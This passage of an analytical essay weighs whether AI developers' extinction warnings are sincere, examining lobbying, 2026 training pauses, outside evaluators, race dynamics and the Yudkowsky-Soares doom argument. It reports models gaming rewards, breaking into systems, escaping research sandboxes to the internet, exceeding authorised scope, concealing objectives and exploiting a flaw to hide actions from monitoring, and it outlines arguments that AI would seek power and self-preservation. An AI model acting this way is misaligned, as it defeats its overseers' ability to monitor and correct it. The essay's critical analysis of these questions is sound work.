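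The record in California supports only part of this. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Anthropic had softened its opposition to SB 1047 after amendments. This record suggests that the company prefers light rules for itself. But a weak law would do little to crush competitors, and both bills were aimed at developers of the largest models, which spared most start-ups. The complaint about open-weight models is harder to dismiss, because a developer cannot recall or monitor a model that other people already run on their own computers. Any strict rule about keeping control of a model will therefore burden open developers more, even if the people who wrote it have no commercial motive.

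Critics also disagree about what the companies want from regulators. Ng thinks they use fear to make governments act. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article arguing that talk of dangerous AI instead helps hold off regulators and leaves the companies in control. Each view could be right about particular companies or rules. But if a critic treats every new law as proof of capture and every missing law as proof that the companies have lulled the government, no event could refute the critic's theory.

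Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This suggests that the company did not expect its warnings to bring only favorable rules, although lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

### Distraction and liability

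The fullest statement of the distraction charge is an article from AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with the American cigarette makers, who met in New York in December 1953 and chose to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a better method, which is to talk about a much larger future harm instead of disputing the evidence of present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. In his view, this makes the present harms look small and suggests that only the companies that make the technology can control it.

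Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed in May, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on the extinction story in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw that it worked.

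The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023, and it could have changed the minds of both executives and politicians. The talk of extreme danger also worked against the companies in Brussels. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on present harms and added special duties for developers of the most capable general models, including the companies that gave the warnings, on the grounds that these models could pose systemic risks.

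The warnings could also distract the public. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said in 2023 that they distract people and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the Statement on AI Risk, replied that ignoring present harms and attending only to them would be equally reckless. In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms.

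The remaining worry is narrower. Legislators and journalists have limited time, so the warnings can crowd out other subjects even if nobody intended them to. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, says in the Prospect essay that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. Anthropic did disclose present harms to its investors. The New Republic found passages in the prospectus about effects on mental health and risks to children. But few voters read a prospectus, and the posts that reached millions of people in September were about extinction.

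Ng's remark about rogue AI concerns liability. He says that if somebody dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer. A company that wanted to avoid liability would describe its models as independent agents and then deny responsibility for what they did. Anthropic does describe its models this way, but it also told investors that people could sue it over harm the models cause. It added that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophe, Nolan reports. Public warnings may make it harder to deny responsibility, because negligence often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a company can hardly claim that it could not foresee a danger it predicted in writing. In the remarks NDTV Profit reported, Ng described an incentive but did not name a company that had acted on it.

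### What the companies' defenders reply

The extinction argument is older than the companies, and so are some of their leaders' warnings. A LessWrong post, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, reprints Altman's early essays on the danger and notes that they appeared before OpenAI existed. Altman had no AI model to advertise then. But he co-founded OpenAI later that year, partly because of the danger, so the warning may have helped to attract staff and donors from the start. The argument's age also doesn't show why somebody repeats it now, since a company can revive an honest argument when it becomes useful.

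A better reply is that many of the largest technology companies play the risk down. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Berlin in October 2026 that the warnings were "cheap" and "made up", according to NDTV Profit. Nvidia profits from enthusiasm for AI at least as much as Anthropic does, so if talk of extinction reliably sold AI, Huang should be among those warning of it most loudly.

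This answers the simple version of the charge, but a critic could still argue that the warnings benefit only companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to everybody and loses money when governments restrict them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and might gain from restrictions on others. If that were the motive, they should have warned more loudly as they needed more money, and Altman did not. He spoke of existential risk in 2023, but by that November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and according to Olson he and his peers had moved on to the threat to jobs by the spring of 2026. In September he was calling for a slower pace. No single commercial motive easily explains all these changes.

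Defenders also cite the academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio made his career at a university. Neither has a commercial model to sell. They are only partly independent, though, because they know the same arguments as the developers and talk to many of the same people. They may have softer interests too. Bengio now runs a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI, and a pioneer may be flattered by the idea that his field could decide humanity's fate. But Hinton is also saying that his life's work may have been a terrible mistake, which seems unflattering. The academics' agreement is stronger evidence than another company statement, but weaker than the judgment of someone who came to the question fresh.

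Finally, warnings can put people off. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, which The State of AI cites, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Nobody knows how much of this the companies' own statements caused. Anthropic has also lost government business because of its caution, though in a dispute unrelated to extinction. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the company has warned investors that the dispute could deter other customers.

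The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* is more cynical and argues that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination "costs nothing". That is an underestimate if customers and governments react badly. But warnings also bring benefits, such as attracting researchers who want to work on safety, and nobody has published an estimate of the net effect on the companies.

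### Motives that nobody notices

All these replies assume that a company acting in its own interest does so knowingly, but several of the critics don't assume this. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not". The Prospect essay suggests that the industry's leaders have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it. In 2023 the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the warnings a form of bluffing, but he summed up his view to Popular Science as "They mean well. Most of them."

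Selection could produce this result without anyone lying. People who believe that AI will be very powerful are more likely to found AI companies. Investors prefer very ambitious founders, and employees join companies whose view of the future they share. After ten years of this, the leading companies will be full of people who sincerely expect AI to transform or destroy the world, whether or not that expectation is correct.

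Showing that the speakers are sincere therefore doesn't answer this form of the charge. They could be sincere and still fail to notice if the danger were smaller than they thought. One way to find out whether they would notice is to look at warnings that outsiders could later check. Outsiders usually can't check a warning when it is made because, as Axios points out, the laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

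### Two models "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. It published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in stages, and in November OpenAI released the full model and said that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since as a false alarm. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to its later strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from each release.

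When OpenAI gave a similar account a year earlier, Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, accused it of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He thought the staged release had been sensible given what anyone knew in 2019. He has a point, because OpenAI had said that people might misuse GPT-2, and a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never happens. Altman has some interest in remembering caution as a mistake, since by June 2026 his company was releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, according to The Star. Still, GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than the announcement had led people to think.

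Anthropic made a similar decision on April 7, 2026. It said that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in software. Skeptics could see this as advertising, since calling a product too powerful for general release makes it sound impressive. This time, however, an outside body, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the central claim by examining the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network from beginning to end, though it succeeded in only some of its attempts and the network had no active defenders. The test confirmed that the model had this ability, but could not show how much damage a general release would have done.

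Results like these should change how far a reader trusts the company. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or to exaggerate, and that a careful company's claims about its models hold up 90% of the time and an exaggerating company's 45%. One confirmed claim then raises the chance that the company is careful from 50% to 67% (0.9 ÷ 1.35), while one failed claim lowers it to about 15% (0.1 ÷ 0.65). With these invented numbers, a failed claim lowers trust about twice as much as a confirmed one raises it, which gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason not to exaggerate.

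The credit for honesty carries over fairly well to a warning of extinction. A company that described Mythos Preview accurately, when it could have exaggerated for publicity, is more likely to be saying what it believes about superintelligence. The credit for competence carries over much less, because Anthropic could watch Mythos Preview break into systems, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to observe.

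Outsiders can also check Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, because the period he gave ends in September 2027. He said "could", so the absence of such an attack won't refute him. But evaluators can test comparable swarms on simulated networks, and if the best models of September 2027 come nowhere near success, he was wrong about the pace.

Alignment is harder to check in this way than hacking. A hacking test shows whether a model gets into a protected system, but a model that hides its aims might pass an alignment test. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

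## Do the developers act on their warnings?

Nobody can yet test claims about superintelligence, but anyone can look at what the people who make such claims do with their money, products and careers. Amodei has written that developers must improve their models more slowly. If he and his peers believe this, their companies should sometimes give up something they want to slow down. In 2026 the companies did so several times, while also building and spending at a record rate.

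### Why costly acts are better evidence

A costly signal is an act that people would have good reason to avoid unless they believed what they were saying. Suppose a homeowner tells the neighbours that the river will flood the street. The homeowner might say this just to get attention. Selling the house at a loss and moving uphill would be better evidence of belief, because few people would accept the loss unless they expected a flood.

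Spending $1 billion on security doesn't on its own show that a company believes its warnings of extinction, because a company that dismisses extinction and fears only thieves might spend just as much. A reader therefore has to ask both how much a company gave up and whether it had some other reason to act. For AI developers, the most likely other reasons are to avoid an embarrassing incident, lawsuits or regulation.

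### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work in 2026. Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or undid | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of RL training on Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
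| April | Anthropic | All changes to its RL environments, for about a month | Faults it had found in its own training |
| By July 20 | OpenAI | Internal access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure during internal use |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack; signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability |
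| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | A model that gained limited internet access |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the pause in training was partial, as smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

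OpenAI's own rules also required it to slow the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, requires stronger safeguards for a model that might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI deserves credit for following an inconvenient rule, but the rule concerns severe cyberattacks, and a company could follow it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released Astra that week.

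The September pause was broader, but it lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

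The pauses of August and September are good evidence that the companies take break-ins seriously, but weak evidence that they fear extinction. A company that thought extinction impossible would still have good reason to stop work after its agents had broken into another company's systems, because it could lose customers or face lawsuits. The US Federal Trade Commission has since opened an inquiry into the AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's earlier pause is slightly stronger evidence that it fears extinction. The company stopped internal access to a model after seeing failures that its tests had missed, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), but it was still responding to failures that had already happened.

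Anthropic's April freeze fits the long-range worry best. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that by spring it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It did all this before the July incidents.

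A model that hides its reasoning is central to the fear of losing control, so this looks like a company acting on its stated beliefs. Still, the company had other reasons to act, since faulty training also makes a worse product and part of the security work was meant to stop outsiders from stealing the models. The account is Anthropic's own, published at the end of August, when the company had to explain break-ins.

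Anthropic's statements in August are hard to reconcile. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, so that pause was probably under way when it made the first statement. It may have meant that it did not need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than Anthropic's pause in cyber evaluations, and that neither company came close to a full stop.

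OpenAI may have taken its most expensive precaution in September, when, according to the Wall Street Journal, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Holding back a nearly finished product loses sales, whereas a two-week training pause only delays them. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a cautious business with no view on extinction might have done the same.

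### Letting outsiders in

Admitting independent inspectors is a promising signal because inspection hurts a careless company more than a careful one. Anthropic knew that reviewers could embarrass it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions.

By October Anthropic had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

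Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval before it publishes. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company, and that Anthropic will fund its evaluation work. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

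Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of the promise. Apollo's team stays for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. By then OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

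Anthropic therefore gave up a fair amount in its agreement with METR, and OpenAI gave up less in its agreements. Both are better evidence that the companies are honest than that extinction is likely, but a company that only wanted to calm customers and regulators after July might also invite inspectors. Inspectors also have a limited ability to predict what a model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings.

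### Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company's expected listing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credits him with acting on his beliefs at his own expense. The size of that sacrifice is unclear, because Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, according to Axios, and technology companies commonly release no shares until an employee has worked there for a year. He probably gave up shares that he would have had to stay to earn, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up shares he already owned.

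The Daily Wire, which suspects a publicity operation, points out that nobody knows what stake Coxon holds in OpenAI, where he worked for longer. If he kept valuable shares there, his sacrifice was smaller. But someone protecting those shares would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, unless he thought frightening claims would raise the price. He may have hoped for fame, but his account had almost no earlier posts, so he couldn't have counted on it. He also took no obvious legal risk, because he revealed no confidential information.

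Even with these caveats, Coxon's resignation is some of the clearest evidence in the record that an employee took the danger seriously. Someone who thought the danger trivial and wanted to be rich would probably have stayed. Most of the alarmed employees, including Evan Hubinger, did stay, but this is poor evidence of whether they mean what they say. Hubinger may think that his work at Anthropic reduces the danger, but staying also preserves a salary and shares.

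### Spending and a withdrawn pledge

The first argument that the companies don't act on their warnings is based on their spending plans. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* also announced that the company had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. Anthropic's plan to spend $518 billion leaked in the same month that Amodei called for a slower pace. The companies also need computing capacity to serve customers, so building it doesn't necessarily mean training dangerous models with it. But a company that has committed such sums will find it much harder to slow down later.

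Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve the leader's advantage, so a leader could propose one without giving up much. The Daily Wire suspects instead that Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI and wanted rules to hold its rival back. Critics can find a selfish motive whether the company is ahead or behind, so neither suspicion counts for much without further evidence.

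The withdrawn pledge is more damaging. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. It introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "no hard commitments", though missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months.

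Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors made no similar promise. The original pledge was therefore less binding than it sounded, and readers who took it as proof that the company believed its warnings gave it too much weight. The company dropped the pledge in the same month that it caught Mythos Preview gaming its rewards, when the pledge was becoming more likely to require a sacrifice. A company that cared only about sales would have dropped it then, but so would one that feared extinction and thought its rivals more dangerous than itself.

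### The race defence

Developers say that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Samuel Marks of Anthropic gave this as one reason developers continue despite the risk, and commercial incentives as another. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The 1,224 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described pressure on every company and country "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down together, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

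A small game shows how the defence works. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives the careful company's result, then its rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company pauses** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **Careful company continues** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival continues, the careful company gets 1 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it should continue. If the rival pauses, it gets 8 by pausing and 6 by continuing, so it should pause. Both companies would be better off pausing together, but neither wants to pause alone. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, the careful company does better by pausing when

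8p + 1(1 − p) > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which is true when p is above one half. Inspectors who could confirm that the rival had stopped would raise p. A company that means what it says should therefore work hard to make such checks possible.

Now suppose the company values winning so highly that continuing while its rival pauses is worth 9 to it, not 6. It will then continue whatever the rival does. It can still say in public that it would stop if the others did, but that would be false.

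The defence also depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rival. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company builds superintelligence first and 40% if its rival does. If the careful company pauses alone, the rival wins and the risk is 40%. If both race and have equal chances of winning, the risk is 30%, so racing is the better choice. But a race leaves both companies less time for safety work. If the hurry raises the risk from each company by more than 10 percentage points, the careful company would make the world safer by pausing.

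If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, building it more carefully would save nobody. The race defence therefore holds only if the danger is serious but care can greatly reduce it. Amodei holds this view of the danger, but it fits less well with Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

The events of 2026 test the defence only slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their RL training that summer, and neither said it would do so only if its rivals did. OpenAI released Astra within weeks and claimed to lead in several fields, so a two-week partial pause had evidently not made it fall behind. But one of its main rivals had also slowed down, so this is little evidence of what would happen to a developer that stopped alone. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before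 models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. No frontier developer has stopped alone for anything like that long. The defence is a much stronger reason to refuse a pause of that length, because a rival could overtake the developer in a year, than to refuse a partial pause of a few weeks, which both companies managed.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause the relevant work and other developers should pause related work. However, rivals who agree to hold back products may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

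### What the companies asked of lawmakers

A company that would stop if its rivals did should welcome laws that bind them all. The companies' record on such laws was poor at first but has improved.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have made developers take specific safety measures before training the largest models. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments that would remove much of the state's power to act before a disaster. After legislators adopted several of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Both companies had warned that the bill could harm smaller open-source developers, according to TechYes' *OpenAI Anthropic share models US AI Safety Institute*.

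SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already joined comparable federal or European schemes. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed direction and called for strengthening SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training. OpenAI had just built its own such monitoring, so the rule would be easier for it to meet than for a rival that had none, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to be careful would ask for the same rule.

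New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill as too broad. The governor signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then both supported it while asking for a federal law. Meanwhile OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that targeted one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, in his campaign for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company donation would be. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, a real cost but a small one for a company of its size.

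Illinois followed in 2026 with the AI Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker said would bring more oversight of large developers and protect workers who report concerns. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a company can support them and still want to race.

Amodei went further in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that governments should have the authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would bind Anthropic too. However, a developer risks little by asking for a strict law while it has little chance of passing, and at the end of September the White House chose a voluntary accord. The harder test will come if Congress takes up a bill that could delay one of Anthropic's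 models.

### How far an act should move a reader

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more an act that requires sacrifice can count for than a statement. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a developer's employee has a 60% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is serious and a 40% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the warning changes the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

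Suppose the same reader, starting again from 10%, learns that an employee has resigned and given up shares, and that the probability of this is 0.2 if the danger is serious and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, and the reader's estimate rises to about 31%. Resignations are rarer than warnings in either case, but this does not affect the result, which depends only on the starting odds and the ratio.

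Such a sacrifice does not raise the reader's estimate of the danger further because sincere people can be wrong. The figures of 0.2 and 0.05 could arise if 80% of employees believe in the danger when it is serious, 20% believe in it when it is not, and a quarter of the believers resign in either case, while nobody else does. The chance that an employee resigns is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 if the danger is serious and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 if it is not. In this example a resignation proves that the person is sincere, but the danger is still more likely to be minor than serious because the reader started with a low estimate.

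The evidence can be weaker still if the companies attract people who already expect AI to be dangerous. Suppose 60% of employees would believe in the danger whether or not it was serious. The ratio is then 1, and even a very expensive resignation should leave the reader's estimate at 10%.

Resignations from one community, like warnings from one community, cannot be treated as independent evidence. Treating three resignations as independent would give odds of 64 to 9, or about 88%, but if the three employees had persuaded one another, the estimate should stay much closer to 31%.

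The same caution applies to some of the outside evaluators. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. Its staff's findings from Anthropic's records are new evidence whatever their background, but their general fears about superintelligence are not independent of Christiano's.

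## The LessWrong argument for human extinction, step by step

Readers can examine the argument behind Hubinger's and Christiano's fears without trusting either of them. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most highly capable systems would have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources. Nick Bostrom refined the claim in 2012 and in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) more bluntly lists reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person or more so, would kill everyone.

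Together these works yield an argument with six premises.

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Training shapes how an AI behaves without fixing the goals it will pursue in new circumstances.
3. The goals it ends up with will differ from what people want, in ways that leave no place for people.
4. Almost any such goals give a superintelligence reason to stay switched on, gain power and take resources.
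5. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win.
6. Humanity gets no second attempt, because the first serious failure kills everyone.

Conclusion: if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies.

In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about in many circumstances, as a chess program's moves tend to bring about checkmate. A system can have a goal in this sense without being conscious.

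Most critics concentrate on the later steps. For the first, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no law of physics keeps machines below the level of human brains, and that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed out of reach. Because the conclusion begins with "if", somebody who expects superintelligence in 2100 can accept it as readily as somebody who expects it next year. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that many people in the industry agree that superintelligence will come and will be powerful, but disagree about whether developers can give it beneficial goals. (The article's own doubt is about whether it would be powerful enough to kill everyone.)

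### What training does to goals

Developers do not write an AI's goals into it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that training starts with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An automatic procedure, gradient descent, then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to make good outputs more likely. The result is a capable model, but nobody can read its aims from the finished numbers, much as a biologist can't read an animal's behaviour from its DNA. Developers can see whether a model behaves well, but two models with different aims could behave equally well in training, for example if one did so only because it was being observed.

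Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a mismatch comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes. It produced people who enjoyed sugar and sex, and for most of human history those tastes led to survival and children. Once people could remake their surroundings, they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. Even evolutionary biologists, who know what natural selection favoured, use contraception.

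In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concludes that even hard training on an exact measure of success need not produce a mind that pursues that measure. He writes that the link between what people wanted and how many descendants they left survived farming but broke during a later burst of technology, when humans were already very capable. An AI might likewise behave well for years and stop once it could reshape its circumstances.

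He argues that training will correct an AI's false belief about how bridges carry weight, because the belief leads to wrong answers, but won't correct a wrong goal that leads to good behaviour in every training example. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope thinks that the comparison fails because evolution does not train minds. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals learn through billions of steps during their lives, and that nearly all of this learning disappears when they die. Natural selection then slightly changes the next generation's traits, but it never directly adjusted anyone's brain after they decided to use contraception. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that produced the behaviour and keeps what the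 network has learned. Pope therefore prefers to compare AI training with how a person learns within one lifetime. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he adds that people come to hold many general values at once, and that an AI can learn from a huge number of written examples of people doing so.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong reply to the book, argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because somebody chooses the trait, looks at the result and chooses again. Breeders usually get much of what they select for, along with unwanted side effects such as breathing trouble in bulldogs. The comparison suggests a more hopeful but less definite forecast than Yudkowsky's. It also leaves out the dangerous case, an AI more intelligent than the people training it, because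 no breeder has ever produced an animal more intelligent than the breeder.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think the difference makes kindness less likely, for reasons they give in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the book's website. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and has to produce a whole brain, so natural selection strongly favours simple solutions. The simplest way to make an animal that looks like a good friend may be to make it a good friend. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so a model can store a vast number of patterns for seeming friendly without being friendly. They give the example of a model that learns to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

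This is a reasonable reply to Pope, but it weakens the original analogy. In 2022 Yudkowsky cited the claim that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" as an example of how people might rationalise away the lesson of evolution. By 2025 he and Soares were using the same difference to support their own forecast. They may be right both times, but the forecast then depends mostly on a theory of what is easy to learn by gradient descent, which researchers can test on real models without reference to human prehistory. Evolution is still one clear case of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that understand it but want something else. This proves that such an outcome is possible, but a single case is little evidence of how often it would occur.

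The economist Robin Hanson raises another doubt in the Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* In his paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that knowing how a mind was formed does little to help people predict what it will want under different conditions. As Hanson suggests in his title, that reasoning seems to apply to any great change, including changes in human culture, whose distant results are also hard to foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that future people will at least inherit human brains. Still, readers who find the reasoning convincing about AI can test it by asking whether they would accept it about their own great-grandchildren.

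### Would the goals leave room for people?

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom stated it in 2012 with some caveats, is that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Suppose that engineers build a very intelligent machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes, which seems harmless. If the thesis is right, the machine need not decide that the cubes are pointless and find something better to do, as many people first expect.

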